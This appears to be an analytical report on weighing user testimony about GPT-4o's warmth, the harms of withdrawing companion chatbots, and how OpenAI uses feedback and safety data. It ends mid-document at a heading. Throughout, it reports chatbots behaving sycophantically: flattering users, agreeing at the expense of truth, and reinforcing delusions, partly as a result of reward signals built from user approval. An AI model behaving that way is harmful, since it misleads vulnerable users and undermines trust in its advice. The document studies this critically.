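Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, paid 490 people to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations on personal topics, without telling them which model was which. It used the API versions meant to match ChatGPT. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations, GPT-5 in 43%, and neither in the rest.

This result could be chance, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference. Excluding ties, the split was about 408 to 366, and one at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time if people had no real preference. The difference in manner is more convincing. Evaluators complained less often that GPT-4o sounded robotic, though they did so in more than half of conversations with either model. They also noted sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of truth) in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and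 2% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI changed GPT-5 in response to the complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made the model use more phrases such as "good question" and said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

Whether newer models are colder also depends on the version. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored the friendliness of several chat models' tone relative to GPT-4o, which it set at zero. GPT-5-Chat (0.26) and GPT-5.3-Chat (0.14) were friendlier than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1-Chat (−0.18) was less friendly. A user could therefore be right that one release was colder than GPT-4o but wrong to say the same of a later one.

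A measurement that agrees with users can be just as flawed as one that contradicts them. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) presents its warmth scores as "objective validation" of users' reports because GPT-5 scored zero. But GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, so the test had probably failed to get proper answers from GPT-5. GPT-4o also scored lower on warmth than o3, a reasoning model.

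### How it felt, what it did and what it caused

Users often combine different kinds of claim in a sentence or two, as in the comments Naito collected after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. One Japanese user described a feeling, saying the old model "felt warmer—like a friend of my heart." An English-speaking user described the new model's behavior, saying it "sometimes contradicts itself." Another made a causal claim, that the old model's warmth and understanding "changed my daily life."

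Users have the most authority over how a conversation felt. If someone felt understood, no score can show that they didn't. But this authority has limits. Byrne (2020) points out in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare* that people with depression may realize only later how lonely they were. Memories of a feeling can also change, especially after a dispute with the company that ended the experience.

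Users see firsthand what the model does, sometimes over hundreds of hours of conversation, and other people can check their accounts against chat logs. Some users also judge the model's behavior critically. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT accepted their corrections even when the corrections were wrong, and others who valued its affirmation as support.

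But users can mistake agreement for understanding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. About 55% chose the sycophantic one when asked which they would most like to continue with. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So when a GPT-4o user says that the model understood them, researchers need to see the conversation to learn whether it did or just agreed with them.

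User testimony deserves the least weight on what the model caused, because users cannot observe how they would have fared without it, and their satisfaction is a poor substitute for that comparison. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested whether it kept to the truth when a user pushed back. It was accurate 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, and 60% with no special instructions. Yet people who worked with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying.

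Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in the quality of the emails people wrote with each version, but with only about 50 writers per version, they could have missed a moderate one. The experiment shows that approval can differ from accuracy, but not that the version people liked less would have served them better.

### Does attachment disqualify a witness?

Some critics go further and argue that developers should discount praise from attached users altogether. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

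1. The model's warmth and flattery made these users attached to it.
2. People judge things they are attached to too favorably.
3. Developers should therefore discount these users' testimony in the model's favor.

Experiments support the first premise. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people randomly assigned to a warmer model became more attached to it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again, even though such models could impair their judgment. But people also become attached to things that help them. Someone whose wheelchair lets them go out alone may become very attached to it, and this is no reason to doubt that the wheelchair helps.

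The second premise is plausible, particularly since people can want more of a chatbot while enjoying it less. But attachment biases some claims more than others. It could easily lead someone to exaggerate how much a model improved their life, but it is less likely to mislead them about whether the model uses short, literal sentences.

How much to discount the testimony depends on how often people praise a model that did not help them. Suppose a model helped 30% of its users, 90% of those it helped praise it, and 60% of the rest praise it because they are attached to it.

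share helped among those who praise it = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

Someone's praise would then raise the chance that the model had helped them from 30% to 39%. If attachment made people the model had helped and people it hadn't equally likely to praise it, the chance would stay at 30%. It would fall below 30% only if those it hadn't helped were more likely to praise it. Critics who treat devotion as a sign of harm are assuming something like this, and they need evidence for it.

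The argument also applies to people who report harm. Grief, anger or a pending lawsuit can bias a relative's account, but investigators should still read the chat logs the relative provides.

### When disbelief is an injustice

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the name "testimonial injustice" to cases where prejudice about a speaker's social group leads a listener to give them too little credibility. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* recounts her example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and, because of racial prejudice, doesn't believe the driver owns the car. Doubting a known liar isn't testimonial injustice, because the listener has a good reason for the doubt.

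Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that doctors often unfairly discount what ill people say because they assume that illness has made them confused or overemotional. They cite a 1984 study of 74 medical appointments, in which doctors first interrupted patients after an average of 18 seconds and let only 17 finish explaining why they had come. They also argue that doctors ask patients for facts about symptoms but rarely let patients' experience change which questions medicine investigates. Dismissing patients can do serious harm, as it did to women with mesh injuries before the Cumberlege review.

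In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) apply Fricker's idea to GPT-4o. They argue that institutions and commentators treated users' accounts of what they had lost as a symptom of dependence. A user's objection then seems to confirm the diagnosis. They accept that chatbots can cause serious harm, but want institutions to justify overriding what users say about their own experience.

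They are right that no testimony could answer a critic who treats all disagreement as a symptom. But doubting a devoted user is not necessarily prejudice, because attachment to GPT-4o, unlike race, is directly relevant to how someone judges it, much as a financial interest would be. The doubt becomes unjust when it spreads to claims that attachment would hardly affect, or when it rests on the user being autistic or having a mental illness. OpenAI also did not ignore its users completely. It restored the model for a time and made GPT-5 warmer.

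Other philosophers and clinicians warn against finding injustice too readily. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that doctors need reliable generalizations about groups of patients to make diagnoses. Byrne argues that some family doctors who hesitate to diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome may be honestly uncertain about a poorly understood illness. She cites a psychiatrist's advice to treat patients' accounts with respect but not credulity.

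*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) found no study that had measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine, and no agreed criterion for recognizing it. The paper reconsiders a well-known example in which a woman being stitched after childbirth says that it really hurts, and the doctor replies that he is nearly finished. He may have ignored her. But if he had only one stitch left, an anesthetic would have meant at least two more painful needle pricks, and his mistake may have been failing to explain this.

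### A painkiller, a delusion and an overlooked aid

A patient with chronic pain may insist that an opioid is the only thing that works. The attachment argument seems strong here, because the drug can create a physical need for itself. The patient knows how much pain they are in and what happens when they miss a dose, but withdrawal can itself cause pain. They may be unable to tell from how they feel whether the next dose treats the original illness or the withdrawal.

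The possibility of dependence is a good reason to investigate, but not to dismiss the patient. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that most people who take a potentially addictive drug do not become dependent, so clinicians screen each patient for risk. If the patient agrees, a doctor can slowly lower the dose, then compare the patient's pain and daily activities several weeks after withdrawal has passed with those before the change. Similarly, a developer would have to look at a user's life to tell whether they depend on a chatbot, since strong praise alone is not enough evidence either way.

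A user in a delusion may sleep three hours a night and say that a chatbot has helped him discover a law of physics and that he has never felt better. He may be right about how he feels, because mania can be exhilarating. The chat log may also show that the chatbot called his theory brilliant. But he can't judge whether the chatbot has done him good, because his illness affects the judgment he would need.

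Some of the benefit may still be real. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that a false belief that a chatbot is conscious can help a lonely or ill person feel understood in a way they might struggle to find elsewhere, but accepts that the harms of delusions may vastly outweigh such benefits. Kidd and Carel acknowledge that psychosis can make someone less reliable. This man's present condition is the reason to discount his claim of benefit, and that reason does not apply to everyone who has had a mental illness or who loves a chatbot.

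The attachment argument is weakest against an autistic user who describes an aid that clinicians had not thought of. Bye and Kuhlmann describe people who find it easier to think with a chatbot because they don't have to read its face, guess at hidden meanings or hide their own autistic traits. Such users can know that they are talking to software. If one says that rehearsing a phone call with GPT-4o makes the call possible, researchers could compare how many calls the person completes with and without rehearsing.

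### When to recheck the measure and when to doubt the testimony

Researchers should re-examine their measure when many users describe a specific difference in a model's behavior that the measure doesn't cover, and people with no stake notice something similar. The dispute over GPT-4o's empathy meets these conditions. Surge AI's evaluators noticed a difference in manner, while Keeman and Keeman used a narrow definition of empathy, told every model to be warm, and tested different versions.

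A better test would start by asking supporters what they miss. Researchers could turn the answers into questions about whether a model joked, picked up on an unspoken worry or offered solutions when the user only wanted to talk. Supporters and people who had never used GPT-4o would then rate that model and its replacement, both with ChatGPT's normal settings, without being told which was which. They would also guess which one was GPT-4o.

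A supporter guessing at random would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. If most supporters could not tell the models apart, their claims about what had changed should count for much less. If they recognized GPT-4o but rated both models as equally understanding, they may mainly miss its familiar style. If newcomers also found GPT-4o more understanding, that would be strong evidence that the earlier scores had missed something.

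Users can already try a simple blind test. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site where people choose between unlabeled answers and then learn which model they preferred. The results users posted were split, but people chose whether to post them, and single answers reveal little about a months-long relationship with a model.

Developers should give testimony less weight when chat logs contradict it, or when it makes a causal claim that a good comparison contradicts. The comparison has to include people like the user testifying and measure the benefit they claim. Kirk and colleagues' null result on emotional health is a reason to doubt that warm chatbots generally improve mental health, but it is weaker evidence against the claims of a user who had relied on GPT-4o for a year.

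Users should also defer to measurements of dangers they are badly placed to notice. A person in crisis may feel deeply understood by a model that has missed the warning signs. Keeman and Keeman's crisis scores have many of the same weaknesses as their empathy scores, but Kirgis and colleagues also found GPT-4o riskier when they tested it in ChatGPT itself. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, including reinforcing delusions. The graders knew which model they were testing, but an AI judge supported the main results.

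The two studies differ on when GPT-4o failed. Keeman and Keeman found that it recognized some crises too late, while Kirgis and colleagues found that it recommended help early in the conversation but less as it went on. Researchers need to resolve that difference, but they can't do so with users' memories of feeling safe. The safety results also don't refute what users say about warmth, because a model can be warmer than its successor and still be worse at detecting that someone is in danger.

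## How should the harm of withdrawing a model be counted?

Someone who was no better off with a chatbot than without it may still grieve, sleep badly or fall behind at work when the developer withdraws it. Whether users suffer when they lose a model is therefore a separate question from whether they were better off with it.

The table shows two invented users who rate their wellbeing from 1 to 10. The model helped Ana, while Ben became dependent on it.

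| | Before the model | While using it | One month after removal | Six months after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Ana and Ben both lose two points in the first month and might write equally anguished posts. Six months later, Ana is still two points worse off than she was with the model, while Ben is one point better off. A survey in the first weeks could not detect this difference.

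Ben's suffering still counts, especially if the company encouraged his attachment. But it is a reason to withdraw the model carefully, while Ana's lasting loss is a reason to keep the model or replace what it gave her. If developers treated distress at losing a model as proof that it had helped, the models that made people most dependent would be the hardest to withdraw.

### What happened when Replika changed

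In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, and companions that had reciprocated users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject."

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Many people were also angry as customers, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update.

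They report that the negativity lasted nearly a month, but their data ended on 28 February, less than four weeks after the change, so they could not see when it stopped. On 24 March the company let earlier users return to the old version, so nobody could then observe how those users would have adjusted to a permanent loss.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favorite app, car or brand, though less than a pet. They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika or a favorite app, which suggests that by mourning they meant more than annoyance. But these were predictions, and Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit the respondents.

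A larger study by De Freitas's group compared the Replika change with the arrival of GPT-5. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the study covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of the total for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health. As with the #keep4o posts, these shares do not measure how many users became distressed. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o to subscribers within days, so their posts from the 30 days after the update do not measure the effects of a lasting loss.

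*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, in both communities, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to showed more signs of poor mental health in their posts. Attachment may make losing the chatbot more painful, but people who are already unwell may also form stronger attachments.

### Nineteen disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a pattern across many such events. The researchers identified 30 occasions when a company changed or removed an AI companion, and had enough Reddit data to analyze 19. The data consisted of 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. To account for changes unrelated to chatbots, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

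At a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 100 posts in 10,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, about 111 would afterward. The uncertainty range for suicidal thoughts includes no change.

Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. Dividing the initial rise by the daily decline gives a rough idea of how long it lasted:

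time for the rise to disappear = 0.056 ÷ 0.0038 ≈ 15 days

That is one day longer than the researchers observed, and the rate of decline is uncertain. The result is consistent with a short shock, but Do and colleagues followed communities rather than individuals, and a forum can become calmer because the most distressed people have left it.

The software that detected distress is another weakness. In earlier tests it classified about 90% of posts correctly. If 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, and the software flags 90 of them but also 10% of the rest, it would wrongly flag 990 posts. These might easily include posts saying that a company "killed" a companion.

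How companies made the change seemed to matter. The increase in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger when they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version for a while. Suicidal expression rose more when a change removed something that had sustained the relationship. With only 19 events, though, these differences could reflect other things about the companies or their users. The researchers also mostly selected events that had already provoked complaints, so their averages may not apply to changes that drew fewer complaints.

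### The closure of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. In the days before and after the closure, Jaime Banks, who studies human relationships with machines, asked 58 users open-ended questions. She published the study in 2024. Most users described a complicated loss, which they compared to a death or considered an actual death. Most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

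Users had learned that the app was in trouble only a few days earlier, according to Scientific American, and Banks got ethics approval within about 24 hours. Moving quickly let her record what people felt and did at the time, including how some planned the ending with their companions. She did not measure how long the grief lasted or whether the recreated companions relieved it.

### China's removal of user-made companions

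The largest case began in April 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim rules on human-like AI services. The rules took effect on 15 July. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) quotes a provision that bars services from flattering users excessively or inducing emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. The rules also prohibit offering virtual partners or relatives to minors.

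They did not ban companions for adults. They call for supervision that varies with the type and risk of a service, but 吕 (2026) points out in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that regulators had not published detailed standards by early July. On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's main chatbots, announced that they would remove all user-made companions. People in the industry told 吕 that the platforms had too many to review individually. Some users asked why the companies had not checked people's ages instead.

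Doubao gave a "product function adjustment" as the reason in its notice, according to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). The company gave twelve days' notice, let people save their conversations until 15 October and directed them to its sister app, Maoxiang, where they could create new companions. Qwen let users export their old conversations before the shutdown, then cut off access to them. Another Qwen notice said human-like companions would shut down on 10 July, five days before the date in the main notice.

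Even the better arrangement failed some users. 姜 interviewed a student who had talked to a companion for 673 days but could not transfer her chats because someone else had created the character. Another woman learned of the shutdown three days after it happened, when she wanted to talk to her companion about a death in her family.

Users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms and gave the suggested replacement bad reviews, and some said they were suing. Many publicly denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". 姜 describes this as a way to win wider support, but people close to some users had also treated their attachment with contempt.

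Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* interviews users like Ana and Ben. Li, a 24-year-old student who had chatted for more than five hours a day, said her companion had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Chen had modeled a companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said it had made her cling to the past. Yet she too was overcome with grief at the shutdown, tried to recreate the companion elsewhere and was willing to pay to have it back.

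Sixth Tone cites no measurement of how former users fared, and it is unclear how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, but the last published count of its companions, more than 8 million, dates from May 2024. ByteDance and Alibaba could still survey former users of both services to see whether those who had three months to save their conversations did better than those who lost access immediately. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the companies would have to account for how heavily people had used their companions.

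### When the loss is practical

OpenAI's plan to retire ChatGPT's Standard voice on 11 December 2026 has drawn a different kind of complaint. OpenAI says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses its newer voice system, GPT-Live. When OpenAI tried to retire Standard voice in 2025, people made emotional appeals to keep it. One user wrote in *Please don't retire standard voice* that losing the support it gave people was "a humanitarian concern." OpenAI postponed the retirement that September.

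This time the main petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, asks supporters not to focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion, on being unable to cope, or on threats of self-harm. Its organizer explains that such messages would turn the discussion toward AI safety. The petition asks supporters to write instead about work, accessibility and the voice mode's steady pacing.

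The advice is open and does not ask anyone to lie, but it means OpenAI cannot assume that few users are emotionally reliant on the voice just because few say so. The Chinese campaigners' denials raise the same problem. If companies treat every expression of attachment as a symptom, users will learn to hide their attachment, and the companies will lose one of their few warnings that a withdrawal could put someone in danger.

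The practical claims are much easier to check. In an older petition, *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface*, a disabled user describes relying on Standard voice when too weak to type. The newer interface at the time interrupted the user's slow or broken speech and did not show a transcript. GPT-Live may not have these faults, and OpenAI could find out by asking people with similar speech to complete the same tasks in both modes, then counting the interruptions and failures.

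Unlike grief, a practical barrier may not fade with time. If someone can no longer use ChatGPT without help, the loss lasts until OpenAI fixes the new mode or the person finds another tool. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that live video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced voice, which is also due to be retired, until GPT-Live can support them. OpenAI could make the same exception for any accessibility need that GPT-Live does not yet meet.

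### How doctors stop a drug

Doctors have long had to distinguish the effects of stopping a drug from the benefit of taking it. People who suddenly stop an antidepressant may become anxious, dizzy or unable to sleep. Because these symptoms can resemble the original illness, patients may conclude that they still need the drug.

A trial can help to separate the two. In a British trial published in 2021, Gemma Lewis and colleagues recruited 478 long-term antidepressant users who felt well enough to consider stopping, and randomly assigned them to continue or to switch gradually to placebo. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. Some of the apparent relapses may have been withdrawal symptoms, and the trial could not show whether starting the drug had been a good decision. But it showed that continuing protected some patients, which their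 fear of stopping could not have established.

A developer that has decided to retire a model could run a similar comparison by removing it in stages. It would choose at random which users lose the model first, then compare their wellbeing with that of users who still have it. Following up over several months would help show whether most people recovered, as Ben did, or suffered a lasting loss.

#### Tapering

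Doctors usually reduce antidepressants and opioids gradually because the body has adapted to them. In 2019 the FDA warned that suddenly stopping opioids in dependent patients had led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to gradually reduce the time people can spend with it. Character.AI did this with users under 18, first limiting them to two hours a day and later barring them from open-ended chat.

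Making the model gradually colder would be riskier. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those told their companion had become cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those told nothing had changed. A gradual change might soften the shock or feel like weeks of rejection. No trial described here has tested whether tapering a chatbot helps, and users would remain exposed to whatever harm the model does during the taper.

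#### Notice

American law generally requires makers of drugs for serious conditions to give the government six months' notice, when possible, before permanently stopping production. Drugs that prove dangerous may leave the market much sooner. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement and a month's notice for the voice modes.

Warning people can help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end. The difference was greatest among those who were most attached. But every extra month of notice also prolongs the model's risks. If the only aim were to minimize severe harm, the longest worthwhile notice would be:

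months of notice = severe harms that notice prevents ÷ extra severe harms per month of continued use

Suppose sudden removal would cause a crisis in two of every 10,000 users, and notice would reduce that to one. If the old model causes one more severe harm than its replacement for every 20,000 users each month, a notice period longer than two months would cause more harm than it prevents. This limit depends on the two rates, not the total number of users, and nobody has measured either rate for GPT-4o. A developer could reduce the risk during the notice period by closing the model to new users.

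#### Continued supply

Regulators sometimes restrict who can start a drug without taking it away from everyone who already uses it. In Britain, two specialists have had to agree since January 2024 before a patient under 55 starts valproate, but regulators have told existing patients not to stop without medical advice. Sidney Wolfe similarly proposed keeping alosetron only for people who had already used it safely.

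A developer could likewise keep an old model for existing users. OpenAI did something similar when it restored GPT-4o, but it let any subscriber choose the model, including people who had never used it. Continued access protects users like Ana but leaves exposed users like Ben, who may be the least willing to leave. Attachment may also deepen in the meantime, as Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests.

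Publishing a model's weights would keep it available permanently. When Embodied, the maker of a children's companion robot called Moxie, ran out of money, it did something comparable through a community project to keep the robot's basic functions working. Doing this with a model suspected of causing delusions would be much riskier, because the developer could no longer monitor its use or withdraw it if the evidence of harm grew stronger.

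#### Follow-up

A doctor who stops a drug can check on the patient and restart it if necessary. A developer that withdraws a model could contact consenting users after one, three and six months, ask how they are coping and direct anyone in danger to human help. These checks would not expose users to the old model any further unless the developer also kept it available for people who got worse.

Some evidence supports letting users return to the old version. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people whose imagined companion had become cold scored 39 for mourning if they could restore it and 51 if they could not. But among people whose companion had not changed, the same offer raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. A developer should therefore explain exactly what has changed and how long the old version will remain available.

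## How do AI developers use feedback, testimony and safety data now?

AI companies receive a huge number of reactions from users, but most are clicks rather than accounts of how a product affected someone's life. OpenAI has explained how such clicks helped make GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025. It has since published estimates of how many users are in distress and tests of how its models respond to them. It has been less open about what it does with organized testimony.

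### How approval shapes a model

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

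Users show they like an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing it over another answer to the same question. People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict their judgments and use its predictions as a reward signal. A choice that took someone a few seconds can then affect how the chatbot answers millions of other people.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the mix of signals matters:

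score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a developer scores answers by giving user approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w. A user wants to quit a job to pursue a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.3, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers tie when w is about 0.43, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns to do in similar conversations.

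Ratings also come from a self-selected sample. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day has far more chances to rate it than someone who opens it once a week. Unless the developer corrects for this, the most attached users have the most influence on the next version.

### What OpenAI knew before the April 2025 update

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

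Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The one discouraging sign was that some of OpenAI's specialists in model behavior who had spent time talking to the new version said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself.

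None of the tests that OpenAI used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly measured whether a model would help malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that harmed people by being too agreeable.

OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded positively. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". To Vima reports that the restored version, from March, was still sycophantic.

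The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the new version at first, but initial approval was the wrong thing to measure. In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' later trial, the warm models' advantage in engagement shrank by more than half over a month.

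The uneasy testers were right, but one case cannot show how reliable such impressions are. We would also need to know how often testers had misgivings about updates that caused no trouble.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if users liked the model. It also said it might let volunteers try some models before release, which would give it more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up, though again from people who chose to take part. It promised to announce even subtle changes to its models in advance, but three months later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning.

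### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of three problems. The last column of the table applies those percentages to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
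|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

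These estimates supply part of the denominator that collections of harm reports lack, but they are uncertain. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 0.07% figure could arise if 0.05% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches four-fifths of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It could also arise if 0.14% of users show those signs, and the software misses half of them and wrongly flags nobody.

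Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people with psychosis use popular software too. OpenAI also did not break the estimates down by model. The share of users with heightened attachment is close to the 0.1% who were still choosing GPT-4o each day a few months later, but the published figures don't show how many people were in both groups.

### What the tests of emotional reliance measure

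OpenAI began publishing scores for emotional reliance in October 2025. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report OpenAI published with the model, reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of the test conversations about emotional reliance, and the October version did so in 97.6%. On a similar test about delusions, psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

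An AI grader decides whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policy, for example by encouraging unhealthy dependence. In a sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The improved model replies that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

The jump in scores probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around conversations its existing models had handled badly. If two equally good models each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated, the older model will score 0% on a test built only from its own failures, while the newer one will score 90%. OpenAI also used the same detailed definitions of good and bad behavior to train the model and to track its progress, so the model had learned what the grader would reward.

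Other evidence also suggests that the improvement was real. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced bad responses about emotional reliance in ordinary use by about 80%. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses to difficult conversations, and they found 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That reduction is substantial, but the new model still gave such answers more than half as often as GPT-4o did.

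#### Scores from longer conversations

A chatbot that behaves well at first may behave worse after fifty messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes tests the company was developing to simulate long conversations, in which an AI plays a difficult user and reacts to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes a table showing the share of each model's replies that complied with policy. The last two models in the table replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026.

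| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 96.5% | 91.1% |

These scores cannot be compared with the 97.6% from October 2025, because the older test judged only the last answer in a fixed conversation. They also count replies, which makes failures look rarer than they would if OpenAI counted conversations. If each reply had an independent 96.1% chance of being acceptable, then in a conversation with 20 replies:

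chance of at least one bad reply = 1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%

For the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the same calculation gives about 20%. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figures lower in both cases. The simulated users are also much more provocative than typical real ones.

Unlike the drop in the emotional reliance score, OpenAI considered the drop in the self-harm score statistically significant. The share of unacceptable replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, because its experiments with real users had not shown an increase in bad responses. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed.

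OpenAI had made a similar choice in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5. Early measurements from real conversations also suggested a decline, but they were too uncertain to confirm it. OpenAI said it was looking into the problem.

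Both launches may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations represent a worst case. But experiments on ordinary users are poor at detecting changes in rare problems. OpenAI's estimate implies that if 100,000 people tried each version of a model, only about 150 in each group would show heightened attachment. If 15 of those 150 got a bad reply from the old version and 20 from the new one, the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't state in either document how large a decline would make it hold a model back, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise to treat behavior as a reason to block a launch.

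OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next release, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Two smaller GPT-6 models performed about as well as their predecessors.

#### What happens to the user afterward

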